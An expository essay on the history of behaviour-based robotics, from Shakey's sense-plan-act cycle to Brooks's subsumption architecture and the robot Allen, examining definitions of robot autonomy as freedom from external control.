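# Behaviour-based robotics and autonomy as freedom from external control

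## The robots that behaviour-based robotics set out to replace

Behaviour-based robotics is an approach to controlling mobile robots that began in the mid-1980s. Its practitioners build a robot's controller from many small units called behaviours. Each behaviour links certain sensor readings directly to certain motor actions to do one thing, such as avoiding obstacles. The behaviours all run in parallel, without a central planner working on a full model of the world. The purpose was to make a robot that could run for long periods in ordinary surroundings with nobody steering it. Roboticists came to call such machines autonomous, meaning free from external control, and George Bekey later made that a textbook definition.

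The mobile robots of the early 1980s came in two kinds, and neither was free in this way. One kind was remotely operated. A person watched the robot, directly or through its camera, and sent it every movement by cable or radio, so the operator did all the perceiving and choosing. This is the bottom step of the engineer Tom Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, where the human does everything. At the top step, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. *Autonomy*, a chapter of an online overview of human-robot interaction, reproduces the scale and adds a working measure for mobile robots, which is how long a person can neglect the robot. For a remotely operated machine, that time is close to zero.

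In the other kind of robot, a program replaced the operator. The robot sensed its surroundings, updated a model of the world, used the model to make a plan, and carried out the plan. This approach is called sense-plan-act, and its best-known product was a robot named Shakey.

### Shakey's cycle

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute in California (now SRI International) worked on the robot Shakey from 1966 to 1972, with funding from the US Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's internal reports, the first of which set the objective of an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments". The vehicle was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range-finder on a movable head and touch-sensitive whiskers around its edge. It had no arm and moved objects by pushing them. The computer was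 a mainframe that exchanged commands and pictures with the vehicle by radio. The team chose this arrangement because they expected small, powerful computers to arrive eventually, and in the meantime they could learn to program the large ones.

A run began when a person typed a task in English at a teletype, such as blocking a particular doorway with a particular box. A program translated the sentence into a logical formula that would be true once the task was done.

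The camera sent its picture to the computer, where vision routines located objects and merged the results into the world model, a long list of logical statements. These gave the robot's position in feet on a coordinate grid, an estimate of how far off that position might be, the rooms that each door joined, whether a door was open, and which room a box was in.

A program named STRIPS did the planning. It had a three-part description of each action the robot could take: the statements that must be true beforehand, those the action makes false, and those it makes true. To go through a door, for example, the robot had to be next to the door, and nothing could be blocking it. Afterwards, the statement that the robot was in the first room became false in the model, and the statement that it was in the second became true. STRIPS chained these descriptions together until the goal formula was true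 in the model. For the doorway task, the chain had five actions: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place.

Another program, PLANEX, then started the actions one at a time. Each action was a ready-made routine that turned the wheels, read the touch sensors and wrote the new position into the model. If an action failed, PLANEX looked for another route to the goal within the general form of the same plan, and it called STRIPS again only if it found none. The SRI reports describe a planned experiment in which an experimenter would put an unexpected box in front of a door. The camera was expected to find the box, the model to gain a new object, and the robot to reach its goal through a different room. That passage reports no outcome. But in *Shakey*, a retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), Peter Hart, one of the builders,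 singles out error recovery as a critical part of the software.

### Why Shakey needed special rooms

Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who became the best-known critic of this approach, held that Shakey worked only because its builders had carefully engineered its surroundings. His *New Approaches to Robotics* describes the rooms as bare except for large blocks and wedges. The walls were a single colour and evenly lit, with a dark baseboard that marked off the floor. Each block had a different colour on each face, so that its edges stood out, and there were so few blocks that one rarely hid another. According to Nilsson's collection, the builders first painted the dark faces black, then changed to red because black returned too little light to the range-finder. They also chose floor tiles without any markings that the camera could detect.

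They needed all of it because of noise, meaning random or systematic error in sensor readings. A robot that keeps a world model has to match each new reading to the model. Both contain errors, because the model was built from earlier noisy readings, and if the robot has moved in between, it is also uncertain exactly how their coordinates line up. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, a paper from around 1990, Brooks considers this matching the central difficulty. Some errors do not average out over repeated readings. His colleague Jonathan Connell found that the compass on his robot gave a different north in different parts of the building. The error was consistent in each place, but he could not tell how large it was without taking a reading there.

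The computer's estimate of Shakey's position drifted in this way because it was based on counting the steps of the wheel motors. After every movement, a program increased the error estimate. Once the error estimate passed a set limit, the camera took a picture of a known landmark, such as a doorjamb, and the computer used the picture to correct the position. This correction depended on clear lines between wall and floor, which a cluttered office does not have.

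Robots of this type were also slow. One pass through the cycle often took between one and five minutes, or longer, so even a good plan applied to the room as it had been some minutes before. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) writes that Shakey and two robots like it, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse, spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting. A faster planner would therefore have sped them up only slightly.

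This mattered less as long as the room stayed still, as it nearly always did. In some of the Shakey experiments, a person the team nicknamed the gremlin secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. The robot did not perceive the move. At best, a later picture did not match the model, and then only if the block mattered to what the robot was doing. The Cart failed because of a smaller change, the movement of shadows with the sun, which upset its estimate of its own position. People working on these machines assumed, at least tacitly, that they would solve the problem of a still room first and then go on to a changing one. Brooks reports that none of the three robots got that far.

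The same thing happened outdoors. In the early 1980s the US defence research agency, by then named DARPA, funded a vehicle meant to follow a paved road using a camera. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it, but the models were badly wrong. Two teams, at the contractor Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon University, then dropped the model. They got their vehicles to follow the road with programs that picked out the road in the image and steered to stay on it.

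How far these criticisms apply to the sense-plan-act method itself is debatable. *Autonomy* suggests that much of the criticism concerns the limits of early robots like Shakey more than the method. That view has some merit. In the retrospective on Shakey, Edward Feigenbaum guesses that the robot never travelled a full kilometre in total. He compares it with three robots at Carnegie Mellon, which he counts among its descendants, that had driven 1,000 kilometres through a multi-storey building by November 2014. Sensors and computers had improved in the meantime. Brooks's complaint describes well what people could build in 1985, but it is much weaker as a claim that robots can never use detailed models.

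### Forerunners and founders

Robots without planners existed before Shakey. Around 1950 W. Grey Walter, a British neurophysiologist, built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, that people came to call his tortoises. They ran on vacuum tubes, sought out light and had no world model. In *Vehicles* (1984), Valentino Braitenberg imagined similarly simple carts, with a sensor or two wired directly to the motors, and asked how a bystander would interpret their behaviour. If the left light sensor speeds up the left wheel, and the right sensor the right wheel, the cart swerves away from a lamp, and the bystander may well call this fear. Brooks considers Walter's robots comparable in complexity and ability to the vehicles in the first half-dozen chapters of Braitenberg's book. He thinks Walter's line of work stalled because vacuum tubes were too bulky and nobody yet had a way to describe a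 robot's activity in smaller parts.

The new approach began around 1984, when several people started, more or less independently, to rethink how to organise a robot's control. Brooks had spent the early 1980s on planning and symbolic models. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, traces his change of mind to the growing complexity of his mathematics. An insect flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons, so he thought it must be doing something simpler. In 1986 he introduced the subsumption architecture, which stacks behaviours in layers. Maja Mataric worked with him at MIT and built a robot that learned its way around a building. At SRI, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling ran a robot named Flakey in the ordinary offices near Shakey's old rooms.

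Ronald Arkin, at Georgia Tech, was another founder of behaviour-based robotics, but he kept a planner and put it on top of the behaviours. Brooks disliked such mixtures because he thought they only postponed the problems with planners.

The first European centre was the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Free University of Brussels, with Luc Steels and Pattie Maes. Maes edited the 1990 collection that Brooks recommended as the most representative of the field. Around 1990, Steels and David McFarland, an Oxford biologist who studied animal behaviour, rebuilt Walter's tortoise experiment with Lego parts and digital electronics. Rolf Pfeifer led a group in Zurich and later wrote a book on the approach with Christian Scheier.

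### Behaviours, reactive and deliberative control

The Brussels robots, whose behaviours Steels lists in *Intelligence with Representation*, illustrate what a behaviour is. Forward movement kept the robot at a set speed by reading a wheel counter and adjusting the motors. Touch-based avoidance slowed the left or right motor, depending on which bumper switch had closed. Light orientation adjusted the two motors until the left and right light sensors received the same amount of light. These units ran all the time and exchanged no messages. When avoidance had slowed a motor, forward movement brought it back up to speed because the wheel was now turning too slowly. Together, these two behaviours made the robot wander without getting stuck. With light orientation added, it could find its way into a charging station that had a lamp on top. It usually hit the side of the station first, but avoidance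 moved it away, light orientation steered it back, and it got in after a try or two.

Here "behaviour" means the control unit. Ethologists use the word for what an observer sees an animal do, and roboticists sometimes slip into that usage too.

Control of this sort is reactive, meaning that the robot's next action depends on its current sensor readings, with little or no stored information. In deliberative control, a program uses a model to predict the results of various actions and picks one before the robot moves. Deliberative control can take account of things that are out of sight, such as a box two rooms away. A reactive robot loses this ability but is faster and less affected by noise. To follow a wall, for example, a deliberative program would estimate the distance and angle to the wall and correct the robot's course on its map. Brooks proposes to define the task as keeping the readings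 of three sonars on one side of the robot within certain ranges. The readings may be wrong about the true distance, but the robot can steer by changes in them as long as its own movement changes them by more than the noise does.

Shakey had something similar at its lower levels. Its routine for going through a doorway was a short table of conditions and actions. The computer scanned the table from the top, took the action beside the first condition that held, and then scanned again. The robot drove through if it was in front of an open door, lined itself up if it was near one, and took a picture if it was near a door whose state was unknown. Brooks points out that these loops handled whatever the plan had left out, such as exactly how a heavy block slides. He goes too far in saying that they used no world model, since the SRI reports describe them checking the recorded position error as they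 ran. But he is largely right that the loops made Shakey robust, and his own robots of the 1980s used such loops without a planner.

"Behaviour-based" and "reactive" do not mean quite the same thing. Mataric's robot recorded landmarks as it wandered and changed its behaviour accordingly. Brooks's first subsumption robot, Allen, had an upper layer that chose a place to head for while a lower one kept it from hitting things. Such robots had no single central model through which everything had to pass.

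### The aim

*Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* gives Brooks's fullest account of his goal, which was to build mobile robots that work over long periods, "completely autonomously, in dynamic worlds". The robots would work in places that already existed for some other purpose, such as an office or a house, and nobody would build or rearrange these places for them. They would also do something useful there for the people who wanted them. Brooks (1993), in *Physical Artificial Life*, indicates how long he meant by describing machines that survive for months at a time without human interference. In the earlier paper, he admitted that no robot built so far came close to what many people dreamed of.

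## Autonomy defined as freedom from external control

George Bekey, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, expressed the aim of these robots in a textbook definition of autonomy. In *Autonomy and Control in Animals and Robots*, the opening chapter of his book *Autonomous Robots* (2005), he writes that autonomy "refers to systems capable of operating in the real-world environment without any form ...". His model is living creatures, which survive for long periods in changing surroundings, find what they need there and adapt within limits. He adds that most robots of his day were not fully autonomous by this standard.

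Brooks anticipated most of this when he set out to build robots that would run for months in ordinary surroundings. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), his paper on the subsumption architecture, he also ruled out any human "intervention, advice, or control". He even left out routine calibration of the sensors by a person, and tried to make the robot's programs correct themselves.

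### The conditions in the definition

Bekey explains that "capable of operating" means the system performs some function or task, whether the builder intended it or it emerges unexpectedly as the robot runs. Even a cleaning robot that spends all day circling a table leg would meet this requirement. Bekey does not mention that, because the definition says "capable", a robot can satisfy it while somebody is steering, as long as the robot could manage alone.

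"Real-world environment" is harder to define. In an earlier article, Bekey contrasts robots with software agents. Robots have mass and can push other objects, and people can touch, hear and sometimes smell them. If the real world is just the physical world, every robot satisfies the condition. But Bekey also writes in the textbook that most robots could survive and do useful work for long periods only in "highly structured situations", and he treats this as a shortcoming, which implies that the surroundings have to be ordinary ones. This does not fit well with his remark a few lines later that robots in the RoboCup football competitions, which he gives as an example of a structured situation, already show full autonomy. Brooks was stricter, because he did not want anyone to rearrange a place for his robots.

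Bekey does not say how long "extended periods" are. He calls the Roomba, a household vacuum cleaner that went on sale in 2002, fully autonomous once its owner has switched it on and selected a room size. Its battery lasted about an hour and a half, which is very short by the standard of an animal but long enough to clean a large room, so he seems to judge the period by the task.

The remaining condition, "without any form of external control", is by far the most demanding, and it raises the question of what control is.

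### Control and what the controller knows

David McFarland, one of the two researchers who rebuilt Walter's tortoise experiment, says autonomy ordinarily means freedom from outside control, or self-government. These two meanings differ slightly, since a rock on a hillside is free from outside control but does not govern itself. Bekey's definition is mostly about freedom from control, and includes a little self-government only by requiring that the system operate.

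Pfeifer and Scheier, in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their book *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), also say that autonomy generally means freedom from external control, but they hold that it is a matter of degree and that nothing is completely autonomous. Every agent, which in their usage can be an animal, a person or a robot, depends on its environment for energy and materials, and often on other agents too. Unlike the rest of the environment, other agents may want it to do something. A rider, for instance, can lead a horse to water but has only limited influence over whether it drinks.

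Pfeifer and Scheier then connect control with knowledge. If agent A knows agent B's internal state and the laws by which outside influences change it, A can put B into any state A likes. The less A knows, the less A can control B. Pfeifer and Scheier conclude that B's autonomy is, qualitatively, inversely proportional to A's knowledge of B's internal state. Autonomy is therefore mainly a relation between two agents, and the same robot can be more autonomous relative to a stranger than to its programmer. A robot that learns becomes more autonomous over time, because its experiences change its internal state in ways that nobody else has followed. A designer who lets an evolutionary process produce the robot knows even less about why it acts as it does.

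This account explains why learning matters, but knowledge is a poor measure of control. A child can steer a toy car without knowing what is inside it. Someone can also know everything about a robot and be unable to control it, as Pfeifer and Scheier's own favourite example shows. In 1961 the psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot on a distant planet that collects uranium ore and feeds on a local fungus. Pfeifer and Scheier call this robot autonomous because it is too far away for anyone to control remotely. Its engineers could know every detail of its program and still be unable to control it, because a controller needs a working connection to the robot as well as knowledge of it. Faults are also a problem for this account, since a loose wire makes a robot less predictable, but few people would say that it makes the robot more autonomous.

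### Four kinds of external control

External control is any influence from outside the robot that determines what it does. Many outside influences do not. In a handbook chapter titled *Autonomy*, Michael Wheeler borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that being in control of something does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer cannot control the wind, but a good one can allow for it, or even use it, and still place a free kick exactly. Similarly, a slope that slows a robot does not control it if the robot's program can compensate. The influences that do determine a robot's actions fall into four kinds: operator control, off-board support, prepared surroundings and designer control.

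Operator control, in which a person steers or commands the robot while it runs, is the most obvious of these. The amount can vary greatly within one machine. Honda's large walking robots of the 1990s worked from a complicated remote control station, but once the operator had started them walking forward or climbing stairs, they made the repeated movements on their own. Some writers consider even fully remote-controlled robots autonomous. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, found that in the broadest engineering usage, an "autonomous system" is more or less any mobile robot, including a remotely controlled Mars explorer.

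Off-board support is computing, power or information from equipment the robot does not carry. According to Froese and colleagues, Brooks used the word autonomous in 1991 for robots without a tether, which carry all their energy and computers on board. Information is a more difficult case. Brooks's 1986 paper includes satellite positioning among the sensors a robot might have. A satellite signal helps a robot work out where it is but has little control over it, because the robot's own program still chooses where to go. Under a European Union working definition from 2016, quoted by Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), a smart robot acquires autonomy through its sensors, by exchanging data with its environment, or both, so a connection can itself be a source of autonomy.

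People can control a machine by preparing its surroundings. Nobody steers a train on a closed loop of track, but the people who laid the rails decided where it would go. Shakey's bare rooms and painted baseboards were less restrictive than rails, since they left the route open, but they determined which situations the robot would have to deal with. A map supplied by a person has a similar effect. Brooks wanted the robot to make its own map even where blueprints of the building existed.

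Designer control covers the goals, values (if any) and possible responses that a robot's builders settle in advance. A robot may run for months without an operator, a cable or special rooms and still do only what its programmers specified. Froese and colleagues cite Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who work on evolving robot controllers and object that such an agent can hardly count as autonomous when its behaviour is "largely dictated by the experimenter".

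Designers have some control over every machine they build. Learning and artificial evolution reduce that control, but someone still chooses the sensors, the learning rule and the criterion for selecting robots for the next generation. No robot is therefore literally free of "any form of external control". Bekey cannot have meant the phrase literally, because his book is about systems that humans create, and he allows their function to be the one their creator intended. The sensible reading is that nobody outside the robot decides what it does while it runs.

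An even more literal reading would rule out people as well. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, recall a 1991 argument by Arie Covrigaru and Robert Lindsay that if prior causes determine everything that happens, independence from outside causes is an illusion for every system. Covrigaru and Lindsay concluded that autonomy is something observers attribute to systems that pursue goals in certain ways. Roboticists do not need to go that far, because they can distinguish between having causes and having a controller, and only the second matters for Bekey's definition.

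### Five hard cases

Bekey himself gives the example of a rock, which exists in the world without external control for much longer than any robot has run. He excludes it because it can neither operate in the world nor exhibit any behaviour. The requirement to operate, though modest, therefore excludes objects that merely exist for a long time without external control.

The speed governor of a steam engine is a more awkward case. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve; when it slows down, they sink and the valve opens again. The governor operates in the physical world, needs nobody while it runs, and can keep going for as long as there is steam. It therefore meets all of Bekey's conditions, although his separate definition of a robot, as a machine that senses, thinks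 and acts, presumably excludes it from his book. The roboticist Robin Murphy's teaching page on autonomy traces the engineering use of the word to the governor, which controlled engines without human intervention. She calls this kind of autonomy computational and distinguishes it from the political kind, meaning "you're not the boss of me". The governor had only computational autonomy, which is all a robot needs to be autonomous in the engineer's sense.

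Pfeifer similarly requires an autonomous agent to function without human intervention, supervision or instruction. Froese and colleagues object that many artificial agents and all organisms meet this requirement almost trivially. Their criticism is fair if the definition is meant to sort machines into autonomous and non-autonomous ones, but less damaging if the definition only describes what an operator no longer has to do.

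A remote-controlled toy car is not autonomous under this definition, because the person with the handset controls every turn. If the car has a bumper switch that makes it back away from walls, it is free of the operator's control only in that respect.

Some robots, such as Shakey, have a computer in another room that controls the wheels by radio. Whether this control is external depends on what counts as the robot. It is external if the robot is only the vehicle, but not if the robot includes the computer. *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, which develops a mathematical measure of autonomy, has the same difficulty, because its analysis assumes a boundary between system and environment, and the choice of boundary matters more than it first appears. Bekey is inconsistent on this point. He says that a robot needs on-board intelligence to do significant tasks autonomously, but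 also that industrial arms may have some autonomous behaviour whether or not their computers are on board. Counting the computer as part of the robot seems better, provided that nobody uses the radio link to intervene, because the processor's location does not change who is deciding. The location does limit how far the robot can go before it loses the signal, which is a good practical reason for Brooks's preference.

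The last case is a robot that works alone but obeys a command to stop. A single command would end its autonomy if "any form" is read literally, but not under the reading that stresses what the robot can do, because it can work without the command. Roboticists disagree here too. Brooks wanted no human advice at all, but Konolige and Myers (1996), in *The Saphira Architecture for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, treat taking advice about the environment as one of three central aspects of autonomy, along with attending to another agent and carrying out assigned tasks. They worked at SRI on robots meant for open environments with people in them, where a robot that ignored people would be of little use.

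How the command works also matters. Wheeler notes that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing without undermining its autonomy, by arranging outside conditions to which its own mechanisms respond predictably. A spoken "stop" works this way, because the robot must use its own controller to recognise the word and brake without tipping over, whereas a switch that cuts the motor power bypasses the controller. In both cases a person can decide that the robot stops, so the robot is not free of operator control over stopping, though it may be free of operator control over everything else.

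### Bekey's puzzle

Bekey notes that the control of autonomous robots sounds like a contradiction, because an autonomous robot takes care of itself, while control seems to imply that a human intervenes. He answers by dividing control into levels. The lowest level keeps the robot's motors stable, so that its wheels or legs do not start to oscillate. The middle level avoids collisions and carries out behaviours such as gathering objects or following another robot. The top level, which he calls high-level control, is supposed to ensure that robots do not harm people, equipment or one another. He compares it to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm a human being and must obey human beings unless that would cause harm. In his diagram, human input enters at this level. He considers low-level control clearly autonomous and the middle level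 generally so, and he expects increasing autonomy even at the top.

This solves half of the puzzle. Engineers use the word "control" to mean either regulation or command. In regulation, a device measures a quantity, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. In command, someone sets the target. In Bekey's example of power steering, the driver commands by choosing an angle for the front wheels, and a feedback loop regulates by turning the wheels until they match it. At Bekey's lower levels, control means regulation, which the robot does itself, so it does not conflict with autonomy.

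At the top level, though, control means command, and the contradiction remains because human input there is clearly external control, which the definition excludes in any form. The comparison with Asimov does not resolve it, because a built-in rule against harm is control by the designer and a duty to obey allows control by the operator. Bekey's expectation that the top level will also become more autonomous adds to the problem, because he put human input there to prevent harm, and that reason still applies as robots improve. He does ask in passing whether more intelligent robots might refuse to obey.

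Hooker and Kim argue that ethical rules are internal to autonomy, because an agent acts autonomously only if it has coherent reasons for what it does, and unethical action always involves incoherent reasons. On this view, a rule against harm would not reduce a robot's autonomy. But the robot would have to act on its own reasons, and the robots Bekey describes would simply get the rule from their builders.

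A better repair is to ask which of the robot's activities are autonomous, rather than whether the whole robot is. A robot can be free of outside control in keeping its balance and avoiding chairs, but under outside control in choosing where to go. Following a 2012 study by the US Defense Science Board, Murphy similarly advises buyers not to ask for "an autonomous plane". They should say which functions the machine ought to take over, such as navigation, so that the pilot can concentrate on something else. Bekey's levels already contain this idea, and he would only have had to drop the word "any" from his definition to accommodate it.

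### Automatic, autonomous and the degrees between them

A machine can also run without a person and still be automatic rather than autonomous. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz describe the usual distinction. An automatic machine carries out a fixed pattern of actions whether or not it gets the desired result, while an autonomous one responds to changes in its environment. A toaster with a timer is automatic, so it burns bread that browns quickly. A toaster that sensed the colour of the bread would be a step towards autonomy.

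Other writers set a much higher standard for autonomy. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, distinguishes three classes of system. Automatic systems react to a simple threshold, automated systems follow detailed rules that people wrote in advance, and autonomous systems find patterns in unfamiliar data and adapt to situations nobody planned for step by step. By this standard, most early behaviour-based robots would be automated at best, because their builders wrote the behaviours by hand. The lower standard is more useful for mobile robots. It separates machines that repeat their movements regardless of their surroundings from those that steer by what they sense, the difference that concerned Brooks and his colleagues.

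But the lower line lets in the governor and the thermostat, which also respond to what they measure. Goodrich and colleagues deal with this by separating how much help a machine needs from how much it can do. They consider every course of events, or trajectory, that a robot's program can produce from any starting point within a time limit. They call this set the behaviour potential, BP. The trajectories that pass through a goal state form the success potential, SP. The ratio of their sizes is the robot's fulfilment:

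fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A fulfilment of 1 means the robot always succeeds without help. Their thermostat must cool a room to a set temperature within 20 minutes, and with a powerful enough air conditioner it always does, so its fulfilment is 1. But its behaviour potential is tiny, since it can only switch the air conditioner on or off.

Fulfilment also depends on the surroundings. In a simulation, Goodrich and colleagues had a robot cross a 17-by-17 grid with walls in the way. When the robot moved in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time, fulfilment was low. The program calculated that the narrow passages carried too much risk of a collision, so it kept steering the robot back to a square near the start. When the robot moved as intended 90 per cent of the time, fulfilment was high, but the researchers had also allowed more time and given distant rewards more weight, so the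 improvement has more than one cause.

Panos Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, combines range and difficulty in one number by multiplying a measure of the goals a system achieves by a measure of the uncertainties it can handle. He too sees a close relation between autonomy and control, since a control system has goals and mechanisms for reaching them despite uncertainty. The governor would score low because it has one goal and handles only a few disturbances. It is much less clear how to count a household robot's goals or measure the uncertainty of a kitchen.

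A chart that Sheridan and William Verplank drew in 1978, and that David Vernon reproduces in his lecture slides, separates how automatic a system is from how predictable its tasks are. One axis runs from entirely manual to entirely automatic, and the other from tasks fully specified beforehand to unpredictable ones. Clockwork is entirely automatic but has a fixed task, while the "perfect robot" is just as automatic and can do unpredictable tasks.

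None of these scales takes much account of the designer. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose analysis Wheeler sets out, grades autonomy by how far the mechanisms that direct a system's behaviour were shaped by its own past experience, how far they emerged from within it instead of coming from an external design, and how far the system can reflect on them and change them. A robot with no operator could still score close to zero on all three.

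Since the scales measure different things, a robot can rank high on one and low on another. The Roomba Bekey describes needs its owner only to switch it on and choose a room size. It works in ordinary rooms, where it spirals outwards until it meets a wall, turns away from chair legs and stops at the top of a staircase. But its designers chose all of these responses before it left the factory.

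## How control is moved into the robot: layers and behaviours

If nobody steers a robot, its own controller has to set the direction of its wheels from moment to moment. Brooks's subsumption architecture and Arkin's motor schemas are two designs from the 1980s that do this. In both, several behaviours may send conflicting commands to the same motor at once. In subsumption, the builder's wiring determines which command reaches the motor, whereas a motor-schema controller adds the commands together.

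### Levels of competence

The builder of a sense-plan-act robot needs a working version of every stage before the robot can move at all, and a change to one stage may force changes to its neighbours. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* divides the work by what the robot can do. Brooks lists eight levels of competence:

- Level 0: avoid contact with objects, whether they move or not.
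- Level 1: wander about without hitting anything.
- Level 2: explore, by picking out distant places that look reachable and heading for them.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes from place to place.
- Level 4: notice changes in surroundings that normally stay the same.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world in some desired way.
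- Level 7: reason about how objects behave and adjust the plans accordingly.

Each level includes the ones before it, so a robot that explores also avoids collisions. Brooks (1985), in *A Mobile Robot Project*, guessed that a house cat would perform at about level 4. By the 1986 paper, he had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2, and most of the levels were still only planned.

The builder starts with a complete controller for level 0, tests it thoroughly and never alters it again. The builder then adds a second layer, which can read data from inside the first and replace some of the messages there. Together the two layers achieve level 1. The builder adds level 2 and each later level in the same way. The robot works from the first layer onwards, and the builder can test each addition in real surroundings.

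Brooks explained the idea in 1985 with a comparison borrowed from the computer scientist Joel Moses. In it, conventional robot controllers are like diamonds, which a single flaw can ruin, while animal brains are like balls of mud, to which evolution kept adding lumps. If one lump fails, the rest is still a good ball of mud, only smaller. Brooks admitted that his understanding of evolution came from magazines and popular books. The comparison explains his aim but is not evidence that a robot built this way will be robust.

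### Modules and wires

Each layer is a network of small modules, and each module is a finite state machine. The machine is always in one of a few named states, and it moves to another when a message arrives, a timer runs out or a test gives a certain result. Brooks found sixteen states more than enough for every module he wrote. Modules can store some data of their own but share no memory.

The modules communicate only through wires, which run from an output of one module to the inputs of others. An input holds only the latest message, so if a new message arrives before the module has read the old one, the old one is lost. The sender gets no confirmation either way. Brooks says that messages are lost quite often. The loss does little harm as long as fresh readings keep coming.

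The Avoid module is a typical example. It waits until it has received both a force, which sums up the obstacles nearby, and a heading, which is a direction that another module supplies. It combines the two into one direction of travel. If the resulting movement would take at least a second, Avoid converts it into a motor command and sends that out. Otherwise it discards the movement. In either case, it then goes back to waiting.

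A new layer can interfere with an older one through inhibition or suppression. In inhibition, the builder connects a wire from the new layer to the output of a module in the older layer. A message on this wire blocks whatever the module sends for a set time, without replacing it. In suppression, the wire goes to the module's input, and the new message replaces the usual ones. The module processes the new message as it would have processed the original, so the new layer can change what the module does.

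A small diagram can show the two lowest layers of Brooks's robot Allen. The letter S marks where a command from Avoid suppresses one from Runaway.

```
Level 1:   Wander ----> Avoid ----------------+
                          ^                   |
                          |                   v
Level 0:   Sonar --> Feelforce --> Runaway --(S)--> Turn --> Forward
             |                                                  ^
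             +-----> Collide -------------- halt ---------------+
```

### Allen and an approaching person

Allen was a wheeled cylinder about 43 centimetres across, with two cameras and a ring of twelve sonars. A sonar sends out a pulse of sound and works out the distance to an object from the time the echo takes. Allen's program treated each echo as a force pushing the robot away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance:

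push = 1 / d²

In arbitrary units, an object at 1 metre pushes with a strength of 1, and an object at 0.5 metres pushes with a strength of 4.

Suppose Allen is standing still, facing west, with only level 0 running. A filing cabinet is 1 metre to the north. A person walks up from the west and stops half a metre away. For simplicity, each returns a single echo. The module Feelforce adds an eastward push of 4 from the person to a southward push of 1 from the cabinet. The total is about 4.1, pointing 14 degrees south of east.

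This force exceeds Runaway's threshold, so Runaway sends Turn a command to rotate and then drive. Allen rotates 166 degrees to the left. Turn passes the command to Forward, which starts the robot moving, and ignores further commands until the movement is over. Collide has been sending halt messages because a person was straight ahead, but they had no effect because the robot was not driving forward. If somebody else now steps into Allen's path, the halt message stops the robot. The sonars then produce a new total force, and Runaway sends a new command.

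Level 1 adds Wander, which produces a random heading about every ten seconds. If Wander produces one during this encounter, Avoid treats it as another force. Brooks does not give the strength of this force, so we assume it is 2 and points north towards the cabinet. Combined with the cabinet's southward push of 1 and the person's eastward push of 4, it gives a heading 14 degrees north of east. Allen still moves away from the person, but slightly towards the random heading. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn. Allen still avoids obstacles because Avoid uses the same force from Feelforce, and the halt reflex works as before.

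Level 2 sends the robot to a chosen place. When Allen has been idle for a few seconds, the module Whenlook inhibits Wander so that the robot stays put while it looks for a corridor of free space. Brooks meant to find the corridor with cameras, but that program was not ready, so a simpler one used the sonars instead. Another module, Pathplan, then sends Avoid a heading towards the far end of the corridor. If a person steps in front, Avoid bends the robot's course. Pathplan gets only a running total, measured from the wheels, of how far the robot has turned and travelled. It uses this to send a corrected heading, without any message about the person. People walking in front of the real Allen made it take a detour, but it still reached its original goal, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles.

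Allen spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a computer room. It hit nothing under level 0, though Brooks notes that the people moving around it were careful to move slowly. Two people working together could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. This is the indirect control that Wheeler describes. An autonomous robot with simple reflexes is easy to steer for anyone who knows them.

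### What happens when a layer fails

In the version Brooks described in February 1985, a layer that detected it could not meet its own standard of performance would give up control to the layer below. But a broken layer may also fail to detect that it is broken. The published architecture does not need this self-diagnosis. A higher layer affects a lower one only by sending messages. If the higher layer crashes or takes too long, no messages arrive to suppress the lower layer's commands, and the robot carries on at a lower level of competence. If Allen's Pathplan stopped working, for example, Wander's headings would reach Avoid again and the robot would go back to wandering.

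How soon this happens depends on how long one message keeps the lower layer suppressed. In the 1986 program, the wire from Avoid to Turn has a time constant of 20, presumably seconds, so a failed upper layer would still block the lower one for that long. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a better rule that Jonathan Connell worked out. A message suppresses or inhibits for only two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so a layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control.

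The protection works when a layer stops sending commands, but not when a faulty upper layer keeps sending bad ones, because these still suppress the good commands from below. Allen's halt reflex gave some protection even then, as none of the upper layers interfered with it. The layers were also not fully independent. Avoid got its information about obstacles from Feelforce, so a fault in Feelforce would have affected levels 0 and 1 together. The separate processors existed only in simulation on a Lisp machine, a workstation built to run the programming language Lisp, so a crash of that machine would have stopped every layer at once.

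### Getting the controller on board

The Lisp machine was separate from the robot. According to the 1986 paper, a radio link carried sensor readings and commands at less than 6,000 bits a second after error correction, and a separate transmitter sent the camera pictures. Flynn and Brooks (1987), in *MIT Mobile Robots*, say the data travelled by cable, so the arrangement may have changed. Either way, Allen had no operator, but like Shakey it relied heavily on off-board support.

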